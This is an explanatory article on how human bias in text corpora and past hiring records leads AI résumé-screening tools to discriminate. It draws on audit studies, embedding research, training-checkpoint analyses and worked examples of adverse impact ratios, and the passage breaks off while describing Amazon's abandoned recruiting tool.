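# How human bias in training data becomes discrimination in AI hiring tools

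## How AI screening works and what counts as bias

An AI screening tool is software that scores, ranks, shortlists or rejects job applicants before or alongside a human reader. Some of these tools learn from an employer's records of past hiring. Many newer ones run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing. Past hiring decisions and human writing both contain prejudice about race, sex and age, and a tool trained on them can therefore score some applicants lower than equally qualified others. Researchers have gathered a lot of evidence on how often this happens and to whom, but much of it conflicts.

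SHRM (2026), a US association of human resources (HR) professionals, reports that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting and lists résumé screening among the common uses. Its research that year drew on more than 1,900 HR professionals, according to *The State of AI in HR in 2026* (House, 2026). The share of employers who screen with AI is probably smaller, because the 27% includes those who use it only to write job adverts or schedule interviews. SHRM reports higher AI adoption, 60%, among organisations with 5,000 or more staff. These large employers receive a great many applications, so the share of applicants who encounter an AI screening tool may well exceed the share of employers who use one.

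### From application to shortlist

Most AI screening follows the same steps. The applicant fills in a web form and uploads a résumé. Parsing software converts the file into plain text or labelled fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. A model uses this information, usually together with the job description, to score or rank the applicant. The employer sets a cut-off, which may be a minimum score or the number of people a recruiter has time to consider. The recruiter reviews the applicants above the cut-off and decides whom to call, while applications below it may never be read by a person.

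In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built a small pipeline of this sort. From real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, they kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and transcribed the interviews. For each applicant, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript. They asked it to summarise the candidate's qualifications, and then to rate experience, professionalism, fit and an overall hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They then converted the recommendation into a yes or a no, using a cut-off of 3, 4 or 5. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use any such system, but an ordinary HR department could build one.

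Bias can enter at any of these points. A parser may drop a foreign degree that fits none of its categories, and a recruiter may rely too heavily on the score. Most research covers the scoring step, which outsiders can reproduce without an employer's cooperation.

### Three kinds of tool

A classifier trained on past hiring records imitates the decisions in them. The developer collects old applications and their outcomes, such as ratings, interviews or offers. An algorithm searches for the combination of features that best reproduces those outcomes, then applies it to new applicants. Gaebler and colleagues explain that such a system predicts the assessment a human would have given. It does not predict who would do the job well, and if past recruiters marked a group down, a system that imitates them accurately will too.

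Software must turn text into numbers before an embedding model or a language model can process it. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A common first name may be a single token, while a rarer one may take several. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) lists this difference in token count among the things that can change a model's results independently of identity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or a whole document. Training sets these numbers from the contexts where words occur, so "nurse" ends up close to "hospital" and far from "welding".

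A matching tool converts the job description and each résumé into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and ranks the résumés by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the job's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For a job at (4, 3), a résumé at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a résumé at (0, 5) scores 15/25, or 0.60. This method doesn't require anyone to label examples of good hires. But any word in a résumé can change its embedding, even one unrelated to the job.

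A general language model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The developer trains it to do this in pretraining, by running it over a body of text called the training corpus and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In post-training, the developer uses example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards to shape how the model responds to users. Gaebler and colleagues credit post-training with keeping finished models from producing the openly discriminatory output of models that have only been pretrained, but warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

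An employer can screen applicants with an already trained model by giving it a written instruction, without any hiring data. For its tests, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used a short instruction that tells the model to act as an HR manager, gives it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asks for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

Vendors also sell models built specifically for hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares one of these, the proprietary Match Score, with general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. Match Score performed better, but the company that owns it ran the comparison, so the result needs outside confirmation. Still, findings about general chatbots may not apply to specialised products, or vice versa.

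### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

Unequal treatment, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, occurs when an applicant's group changes the decision, for example when the same résumé is rejected because the applicant is a woman. Unequal impact, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule that never mentions a group still screens out a larger share of its members than of other applicants. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) illustrates the difference with two lawsuits from 2019 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law. In one, the agency alleged that staff at two shops of a retail chain had told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs, which would be unequal treatment. In the other, it alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test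 had a disparate impact on women, although every applicant took the same test.

You can test for unequal treatment by changing an applicant's group while holding everything else fixed, and for unequal impact by comparing the share of each group that the tool selects. The usual measure of unequal impact is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Under the EEOC's "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

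The ratio is only a warning of possible bias. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in ten. The men might also have been better qualified, which could produce the same ratio as a biased tool.

The result can also depend heavily on the cut-off score. When Gaebler and colleagues selected only the teaching applicants with the top score of 5, the model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones. At a cut-off of 4 it favoured white applicants, and at 3 there was little difference between the groups. Only the cut-off changed, not the scores, though the sample was too small for precise estimates. An employer who raises the cut-off to shorten the shortlist may therefore change which group the tool disadvantages without changing the model.

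### Overt bias, covert bias and proxies

A model shows overt bias when it describes or treats a group differently in response to a direct question that names the group. For example, a recruiter might ask a chatbot whether women make good site managers and get a more doubtful answer than for men. Covert bias is bias that such direct questions miss. It can occur when the input suggests a person's group without naming it, or when the task doesn't ask about the group directly.

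Bias can enter through cues that signal an applicant's group even when the application doesn't state it. Keita and colleagues cite experiments by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. A cover letter with features of that dialect could disadvantage an applicant in the same way, even if it never mentions race.

Bias can be hard to spot when a prompt names a group openly but asks about something else. Suppose a manager describes a man and a woman with equal records and asks which of them should lead a project and which should keep the minutes. A model that would never state that men make better leaders might still choose the man to lead nearly every time. Bai and colleagues (2025) found models that pass explicit tests of bias but still show stereotyped preferences when comparing two candidates. An employer who checks a tool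 only by asking for its opinion of various groups would miss both this bias and the dialect effect.

Even when an application doesn't state an applicant's group, it can contain proxies, which are features correlated with group membership, such as a college, a hobby or a spoken language. Some proxies are also qualifications. Fluent Spanish, for example, is a clue to an applicant's likely background, but it is also useful in many customer service jobs. Giving it a higher score may be justified for one job and indefensible for another, so no general rule can determine which words to delete.

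A name signals a group without stating it, so strictly speaking a tool that reacts to names shows covert bias of the input kind. But names need separate handling because they are a far stronger signal than hobbies. Gaebler and colleagues changed the names, pronouns and similar details in their applications, then asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Keita and colleagues gave models fuller profiles that also included affiliations and languages. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the white versions in only 8% of answers, mostly because the models replied that they could not tell.

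Name tests are also the best-known check on a hiring model, so developers have had good reason to tune their models for them. A model's good result with names is therefore weak evidence about how it responds to dialect or hobbies. Keita and colleagues point out that a name conveys something about education, income and citizenship as well as race.

### The human baseline

Whether a biased tool makes hiring worse depends on how recruiters behaved without it. The standard way to measure this is a correspondence audit, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name, and compare the replies. Because researchers assign the names at random, a systematic difference in replies must come from the name.

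An older method sent pairs of actors to real interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that two people never match in every respect and that the actors knew what the study was about. Written applications avoid both problems, but they measure only the first reply, not what happens at interview. The written-application design is easy to apply to software, and most audits of hiring models use it.

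Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, they gave one résumé a white name and the other a name that Massachusetts birth records showed to be distinctively Black. Résumés with white names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with one for every 15 with Black names. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience. A stronger résumé brought white applicants nearly 30% more callbacks but helped Black applicants less.

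Kline and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale between 2019 and 2021. They chose 108 very large US companies and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, all in different counties. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with a distinctively white name on one application in each pair and a distinctively Black name on the other. They measured whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

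| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | nearly 5,000 | 83,643 |
| Callback rate, white names | about 1 in 10 | 25.1% |
| Callback rate, Black names | about 1 in 15 | 23.0% |
| Callback gap (white minus Black) | about 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Adverse impact ratio | about 0.67 | 0.92 |

Gao and colleagues give the 3.2-point figure for the older study; the ratios are calculated from the callback rates. The gaps in the two experiments are fairly close in percentage points but far apart as ratios, because the later applicants heard back much more often. The 0.92 ratio is also a reason for caution about the four-fifths rule. It would pass, even though an experiment with more than 83,000 randomised applications leaves no serious doubt that Black names reduced applicants' chances of a reply.

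Discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues found no average gap between men and women, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Later papers give different figures for the racial gap in this experiment. Keita and colleagues quote 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues quote 1.6, which they describe as the gap after allowing for differences between employers and occupations. The original article supports the higher figure. It reports a raw difference of 2.0 points and an estimate of 2.05, which it rounds to 2.1, after controlling for region, timing and the other résumé details. Its main text contains no average of 1.6. The closest match to the analysis Gao and colleagues describe, a model with separate effects for companies and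 job titles, is reported with a mean gap of 1.96.

In the article, the number 1.6 refers to other quantities. One is the gap within a narrow reference group, men under 40 with no listed club, pronouns or associate degree. Another is a measure of how much companies differ from one another. The choice of baseline also changes how a language model compares with humans. Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 2.12 points in a language model from 2023 and describe it as larger than the human gap, but it is practically the same if the human gap is 2.1.

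Even this baseline may not be purely human. The applications went in through company websites, and 83 of the 108 companies ran theirs on an outside platform, a type of product often advertised as offering automated screening. Kline and colleagues found that the racial gap varied little between platforms, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 1.9 between companies. They reported that platforms account for 0.1% of the variation between companies, apparently a decimal error, since their own standard deviations imply about 10%. Either way, platforms explain only a small part of why some companies discriminated more than others. This comparison would not detect a bias that all the platforms shared.

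## How stereotypes pass from text into a language model

If a general language model that has never seen an employer's hiring records scores equally qualified people differently, that tendency must have come from its training. Much of the tendency seems to come from pretraining.

### Why predicting words stores associations

To predict text well, a model has to learn which words tend to appear together. "The surgeon picked up the" is more likely to continue with "scalpel" than with "trowel". The model learns patterns about people in the same way. If writers mention nurses mostly alongside "she", training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give "she" a higher probability near "nurse", because this reduces its prediction errors. Training doesn't distinguish a useful fact about surgery from a stereotype about nurses, because both are regularities in the text.

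Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(x, y) = log2 [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of text windows (stretches of, say, a few dozen words) that contain the word x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 windows, with "nurse" in 1,000 of them and "she" in 50,000. If the two words were unrelated, about 5% of the "nurse" windows, or 50, would also contain "she". If the actual number is 200, the words occur together four times as often as expected, and the PMI is log2 4, or 2 bits. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a negative PMI means the words occur together less often than expected.

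The association helps a predictor, which should now put the chance that a "nurse" window contains "she" at 20% instead of 5%. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually occurred, and the better estimate lowers it by about 0.2 bits per window on average. That gain is small, but it recurs many times in a large corpus.

Raw counts can mislead, though. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times as common in writing as "female nurse", since people often leave common assumptions unsaid. A program that counted only those two phrases would associate nursing with men. Embeddings partly avoid this mistake because they draw on all the contexts in which a word occurs. "Nurse" shares many of its contexts with words for women, so its embedding is closer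 to "female" than to "male".

### Early evidence from word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a widely used set of embeddings, which represent each word as 300 numbers and were derived from Google News articles. Subtracting one word's numbers from another's captures the relationship between the words, so "man" minus "woman" gives roughly the same result as "king" minus "queen", and also as "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". When the researchers ranked occupations from most "she" to most "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end. Professional journalists wrote most of the articles, so the pattern didn't depend on cruder text from elsewhere on the internet.

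They also found indirect bias, in which two words that don't mention gender are linked because of it. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of that association to gender. A matching tool built on such embeddings could therefore rank an applicant who plays softball higher for a reception job and lower for others, even with the name removed. The researchers gave a similar example from web search, in which the embeddings could rank one computer science student's page above another's when the pages were identical except for the names John and Mary, with John's placed higher.

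A standard test soon followed. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from their reaction times. Their version for embeddings uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It needs two lists of target words, X (programmer, engineer) and Y (nurse, teacher), and two lists of attribute words, A (he, man) and B (she, woman). The first step computes how much closer each target word w is to A than to B:

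s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d compares the two target lists:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In an invented example, programmer scores 0.10, engineer 0.06, nurse −0.12 and teacher −0.04. The first two average 0.08 and the last two −0.08. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.086, so d is 0.16 / 0.086, or about 1.9. To test whether the result could be chance, the researcher shuffles the target words between the two lists and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. Real tests need longer lists because four words allow only six splits, so even a result this extreme would have a one-in-six probability of arising by chance.

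Caliskan and colleagues applied this method to a model trained on ordinary web text and reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) describes one result, in which words such as "executive" and "career" were closer to male names, and words such as "home" and "family" were closer to female names. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) that the test systematically overestimates bias, so a high d is poor evidence of an association's strength.

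### When the bias appears during training

These older embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers. Modern language models compute new numbers for a word in each context, and they go through several stages of training. To study when models acquire stereotypes, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models. The main OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

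The researchers used two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it, for example by calling Italy full of lazy people or full of diligent ones. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. In principle, 50% means no preference. The CrowS-Pairs scores for the smallest OLMo 2 model developed as follows:

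| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

Yahia and colleagues place the steep part of the rise within the first 6.82% of pretraining, but the scores suggest that much of it happens even earlier. Nearly two-thirds of the total increase had occurred by step 10,000, about 0.5% of the way through.

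The model in the top row has random numbers and therefore no stereotypes, yet it scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 57% of the gender pairs and only 21% of the religion pairs, presumably because of how the sentences break into tokens. So 50% isn't a reliable neutral point, and changes during training are easier to interpret than levels. For example, the final religion score of 44% is below 50% but more than double the starting score, so it doesn't mean that the model reversed religious stereotypes.

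Bias rose as the model got better at predicting text. Across sets of checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with performance on a test of guessing the last word of a story passage. But any two quantities that both rise early in training will correlate, so this alone is weak evidence that one caused the other.

Comparing the model with its training corpus is more informative. For each sentence pair, the researchers calculated the PMI between the group and the stereotyped word, and subtracted the PMI between the group and the alternative. For the example above, that is PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent), where two words count as occurring together if they are within 40 words of each other. They then tested whether pairs with a larger difference also produced a stronger stereotyped preference in the model, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There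 was no such relationship before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant in both the OLMo 2 model and the Pythia model they examined, on both sets of pairs. This fits the idea that models learn stereotypes as ordinary co-occurrence patterns, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not remove the sentences that link Italy with laziness and retrain the model.

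Chance also affects a model's bias, because a random seed sets the model's starting numbers and the order in which it reads the data. Ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds scored within 4 points of each other on CrowS-Pairs overall, but 19 points apart on physical appearance. That category has only 72 pairs, so the gap is 14 pairs. Even so, a developer's result for one category from one training run may be due to chance.

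The researchers also compared 25 models of about a billion parameters trained on different mixtures of text, called data recipes. If biased websites were the main problem, dropping them should help, but the results were mixed:

- Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests. It moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests, and the overall CrowS-Pairs score barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.3%.
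- Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.
- A mixture of two corpora, with three-quarters from one and a quarter from the other, scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either corpus alone.

The largest improvement came from a very strict filter for educational text, which lowered one corpus's score on CrowS-Pairs from 59.2% to 52.0%. On StereoSet, the same filter lowered the score only from 61.9% to 60.0%. The filter seems to have removed most of the bias measured by CrowS-Pairs but little of the bias measured by StereoSet, which is a good reason not to rely on either test alone.

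Post-training changed the scores very little. To see why, Yahia and colleagues looked inside three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, using a technique called activation patching. They added random noise to the word that names the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original internal state at one position and layer at a time, and measured how much of the preference returned:

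recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 1 means the preference returned in full, and 0 means none of it did. The positions and layers that mattered were nearly the same before and after post-training. Moving internal states between the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model, in either direction, worked about as well as using the model's own. But the strength of particular stereotypes did shift, with the preference for stereotypes about professions growing by 14.1% in the OLMo 2 model and shrinking by 8.9% in the Llama model.

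Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires action during pretraining. Their evidence for where the bias arises is stronger than their evidence for this remedy, since none of the 25 recipes removed the bias on both tests. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and commercial screening tools may run on much larger ones. They also measured the probability of ready-made sentences, and post-training can change how a model answers a direct question without changing those probabilities. They tried multiple-choice questions too, but the smaller models tended to pick a particular answer letter regardless of the question. Most importantly, comparing the probabilities of paired sentences does not show how a model would make hiring decisions. A model can give a slightly higher probability to a sentence about lazy Italians and still score two résumés identically.

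### What the corpus leaves out or distorts

From co-occurrence, a model can learn about people only as they appear in its corpus, and some groups' own writing hardly appears there. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many but not all African Americans speak, as do some other people. It has a consistent grammar, with forms such as "he be driving" for a habitual action and "he at home" without "is". Most published writing uses Standard American English (SAE).

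Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic classifier to search 12 open pretraining corpora for AAE. In the general-purpose corpora, AAE made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. In the mixture used to train the OLMo 2 models, the share was about 0.02%, or one document in 5,000. In FineWeb-Edu, which is restricted to educational text, it was 0.0009%.

Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics checked a sample of the texts the classifier had labeled as AAE in C4, a common web corpus. They saw no AAE features in most of the texts, and many were only lists of search terms or the names of rappers. But the classifier learned from Twitter posts, so it may also miss AAE in other kinds of writing.

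Filtering explains part of the shortage. C4's creators discarded every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. Deas and colleagues calculated that this step removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as AAE. Newer filters use a model to score each document for language, toxicity or quality, and keep those that score well. The researchers ran 16 of these filters on equal numbers of AAE and SAE web texts, and 13 were more likely to keep the SAE texts.

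Better filters alone wouldn't solve the problem. In the researchers' tests, 11 of the 16 filters scored AAE transcripts of natural conversation higher than AAE song lyrics or tweets. But these transcripts are scarce online, so they rarely reach the filter. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filtering.

Much of the AAE that remains isn't everyday speech. About 12% of the documents classified as AAE in the filtered version of C4 share substantial passages with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers judged that 51% of the texts in which they recognised AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have been written by a human. The others included forum posts with exaggerated dialect and companies' social media accounts, one of which told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. A model trained on such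 material learns the dialect mainly from songs, advertising and caricature, and seldom from job applications or reports to managers.

The speakers also judged that about a quarter of the AAE texts reinforced stereotypes. They agreed about this no more than they would have by chance, so the figure is weak evidence. They agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text. Deas and colleagues studied only the corpora and didn't test whether these gaps make a model treat AAE speakers worse.

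### Whether models mirror society

Even if most truck drivers are men, a model that describes truck drivers as men can misrepresent the workforce. People write about some workers more than others, and a model may then exaggerate the patterns in what they wrote. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites an earlier example of such exaggeration, work by Zhao and colleagues (2017) in which image-labelling models showed more gender bias than the data used to train them.

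In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to invent profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, such as a chef. Each request was separate, so a model could not adjust a profile to balance earlier ones. They then compared the resulting profiles, over 1.5 million in total, with official US labour statistics.

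The models usually gave all or most profiles for an occupation the same gender. In the typical occupation, that gender accounted for every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini. When it matched the real majority, the models exaggerated that majority. For example, men made up a larger share of the truck driver and electrician profiles than of real workers in those jobs. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation (16%), the dominant gender in the profiles was the minority among real workers. Women were the dominant gender in 20 of those 27 cases.

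| | US workforce | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| Chefs who are women | 23% | 59% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Software developers who are women | 20% | 85% (Gemini) |
| Engineers who are women | 15% | 78% (Gemini) |
| Housekeepers who are Hispanic | about half | 99.9% (Gemini) |
| Median pay gap in favour of men, within occupations | $7,592 | $0 in three models, $750 in Gemini |

A single model can copy one fact about the workforce, exaggerate another and reverse a third. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that Google's efforts to make Gemini's output more diverse explain many of its reversals, though they could not inspect its training. Gemini still portrayed almost every housekeeper as Hispanic. On pay, the models ranked occupations fairly accurately but nearly erased the gap between men and women.

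Race showed a more consistent pattern. On average, the models underrepresented Black workers by 9 percentage points, which removed them almost entirely from many occupations. They also underrepresented white workers by 31 points, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Part of the white shortfall is probably due to a difference in counting, because the official statistics can record one worker as both Hispanic and white, whereas the models gave more than one label in under 1% of profiles.

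Asking a model for a single profile is also asking for a typical person, so the model can reasonably describe the most likely type every time. The results are distorted only when someone treats thousands of these profiles as a population. The profiles therefore provide little evidence of how a model would score a real woman who applies for an engineering job.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) is more relevant to hiring. The researchers chose age because it can be checked against facts. US census data show no clear age difference between working men and women, but women appeared younger than men in the nearly 1.4 million online pictures and videos they examined, from sources such as Google, YouTube and Wikipedia. In sales jobs, women were older than men in every census year examined, but appeared younger in Google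 Images.

The researchers found the same slant in text. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model trained on web text, associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" or "chairman of the board", with each gender and with younger or older people. The more strongly the model associated a category with men, the more it tended to associate that category with older people, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar patterns. A model that accurately reproduced what is on the internet would therefore still misrepresent the workforce.

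Guilbeault and colleagues then asked GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. Requests for the same occupation differed only in the name, but the model made the women 1.6 years younger on average than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience.

Finally, they had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.2 points over 30 years. That difference would matter only where applicants' scores are close together around a cut-off. Older men scored highest, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The model had written the résumés it was scoring, and the older applicants presumably had longer careers, so the experiment doesn't show how it would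 score a man and a woman with identical records.

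## How past hiring decisions teach a tool to discriminate

A model can also learn bias from an employer's own records of past applications and their outcomes. These records contain the prejudices of the recruiters and managers who made the decisions, though they may seem a safer guide than text from the internet because they describe real applicants for real jobs.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is an influential early account of this problem. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarised its argument for the EEOC. Employers at the time hoped that data mining would replace recruiters' hunches with evidence. Barocas and Selbst agreed that it could, but argued that a tool could also discriminate without anyone intending it. The causes they described were how a good employee is defined, which past examples the tool learns from, how detailed the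 records are, and whether the data contains proxies for protected traits. They thought employers would rarely use such tools to hide deliberate discrimination, because doing so is costly and discrimination is already hard to prove.

### Choosing what to predict

Employers' records don't directly measure who is a good employee, so the developer has to choose a substitute that the employer did record, such as whether it hired the applicant, whether it later promoted them, or how highly a manager rated them. Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable people will disagree about the right choice, and that each option can affect groups differently.

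The choice of what to predict also determines whose judgement the model learns. A record of who got an interview reflects a recruiter's opinion of a résumé, while a performance rating reflects a manager's opinion of someone's work. Interview decisions are convenient because every past applicant has one, whereas only the people the employer hired have ratings. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) notes that developers commonly train hiring algorithms to predict the human decision.

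Employers who buy a tool may not know which target its developer trained it to predict. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) examined what vendors had disclosed about how they built their assessments, tested them and checked them for bias. They wrote that little was known about how these methods worked in practice, and explored the risks of using different data and targets. A vendor's claim to have removed bias is hard to interpret if the target is unknown, because a model can accurately predict a target that is itself biased.

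### Biased labels

The outcome recorded for each past application is its label. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) separates the true outcome, Y, from the recorded label, Ỹ, which stands in for Y because nobody can measure Y directly. In hiring, Y might be whether a person can do the job, and Ỹ whether a recruiter advanced them. Label bias occurs when a person's group affects Ỹ, so that equally able people get different labels.

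Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, are qualified. Past recruiters advanced 90% of the qualified people in group A (270) and 60% of those in group B (180), and nobody else. A model that predicts these decisions perfectly selects 27% of group A and 18% of group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, although the groups are equally qualified. If the developer checks the model against the same kind of records, it will appear to be 100% accurate, even though it misses 30 qualified people in group A and 120 in group B.

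A less accurate model can do even more harm. Suppose the records show each applicant's group and whether they were qualified, but nothing that explains why recruiters rejected particular qualified people. The model's best estimate is that every qualified person in group A has a 90% chance of advancing and every qualified person in group B has a 60% chance. If the employer has room for 300 people, the 300 qualified people in group A fill every place. The model advances nobody from group B, where recruiters had advanced 180 people, because a ranking depends only on whose score is higher.

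### Small samples and missing detail

Even if recruiters judged every applicant fairly, their records could still mislead a model, because some groups may have rarely applied or recruiters may never have sought them out. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a job in which a few older employees and many younger ones excel, but the two groups have different backgrounds. A model trained on these employees mostly learns what successful younger workers have in common, and gives too little weight to the qualities that predict success among older applicants.

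Records can also lack detail. Employers give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, which may reveal little about the person's skills. If members of a group are less likely to have attended a prestigious college, a model that relies on reputation will overlook more of the group's capable members. More detailed information would help. Barocas and Selbst report that some companies used new sources of data to find skilled people whom others missed, which also made their customers' workforces more diverse. But a college's name costs nothing to collect, so an employer may decide that better information is not worth the expense.

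### Why deleting the group column fails

Deleting the column that records race or sex before training does little to prevent discrimination if other columns contain much of the same information. Barocas (2019) discusses such columns as "redundant encodings" in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*.

To see the effect, add a proxy to the example above. Suppose 80% of group B and 10% of group A attended one of a particular set of colleges, and that attending them has no connection with being qualified. The recruiters ignored colleges and simply favoured group A, as before. Their decisions on the 600 qualified applicants now look like this:

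| | Qualified, group A | Qualified, group B | Advanced by recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the listed colleges | 30 | 240 | 171 of 270 (63%) |
| Attended other colleges | 270 | 60 | 279 of 330 (85%) |

A model without the group column learns that the listed colleges reduce an applicant's chances. If the employer has 330 places, all of them go to qualified people from other colleges: 270 from group A and 60 from group B. The selection rates are 27% and 6%, a ratio of 0.22. If the developer had kept the group column, 300 places would have gone to people from A and 30 to people from B, a ratio of 0.10. Deleting the column raised the ratio slightly but left it far below the recruiters' own 0.67. It also harmed the 30 qualified people in group A who attended the listed colleges.

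The developer could delete the college column too, but other features can cause the same problem, and even a résumé without a name contains many clues to the applicant's identity. Some proxies, like fluent Spanish, are also useful to employers. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built a tool to predict which employees would soon leave and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because many neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also indicate race, so Evolv left it out, though other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a group before an employer should stop using it, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

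### The Amazon recruiting tool

The best-known tool that learned from past applications is one that Amazon developed and abandoned. Dastin (2018) first reported this for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous people familiar with the project. They said Amazon had been building the programs since 2014 to score applicants from one to five stars. Its team created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

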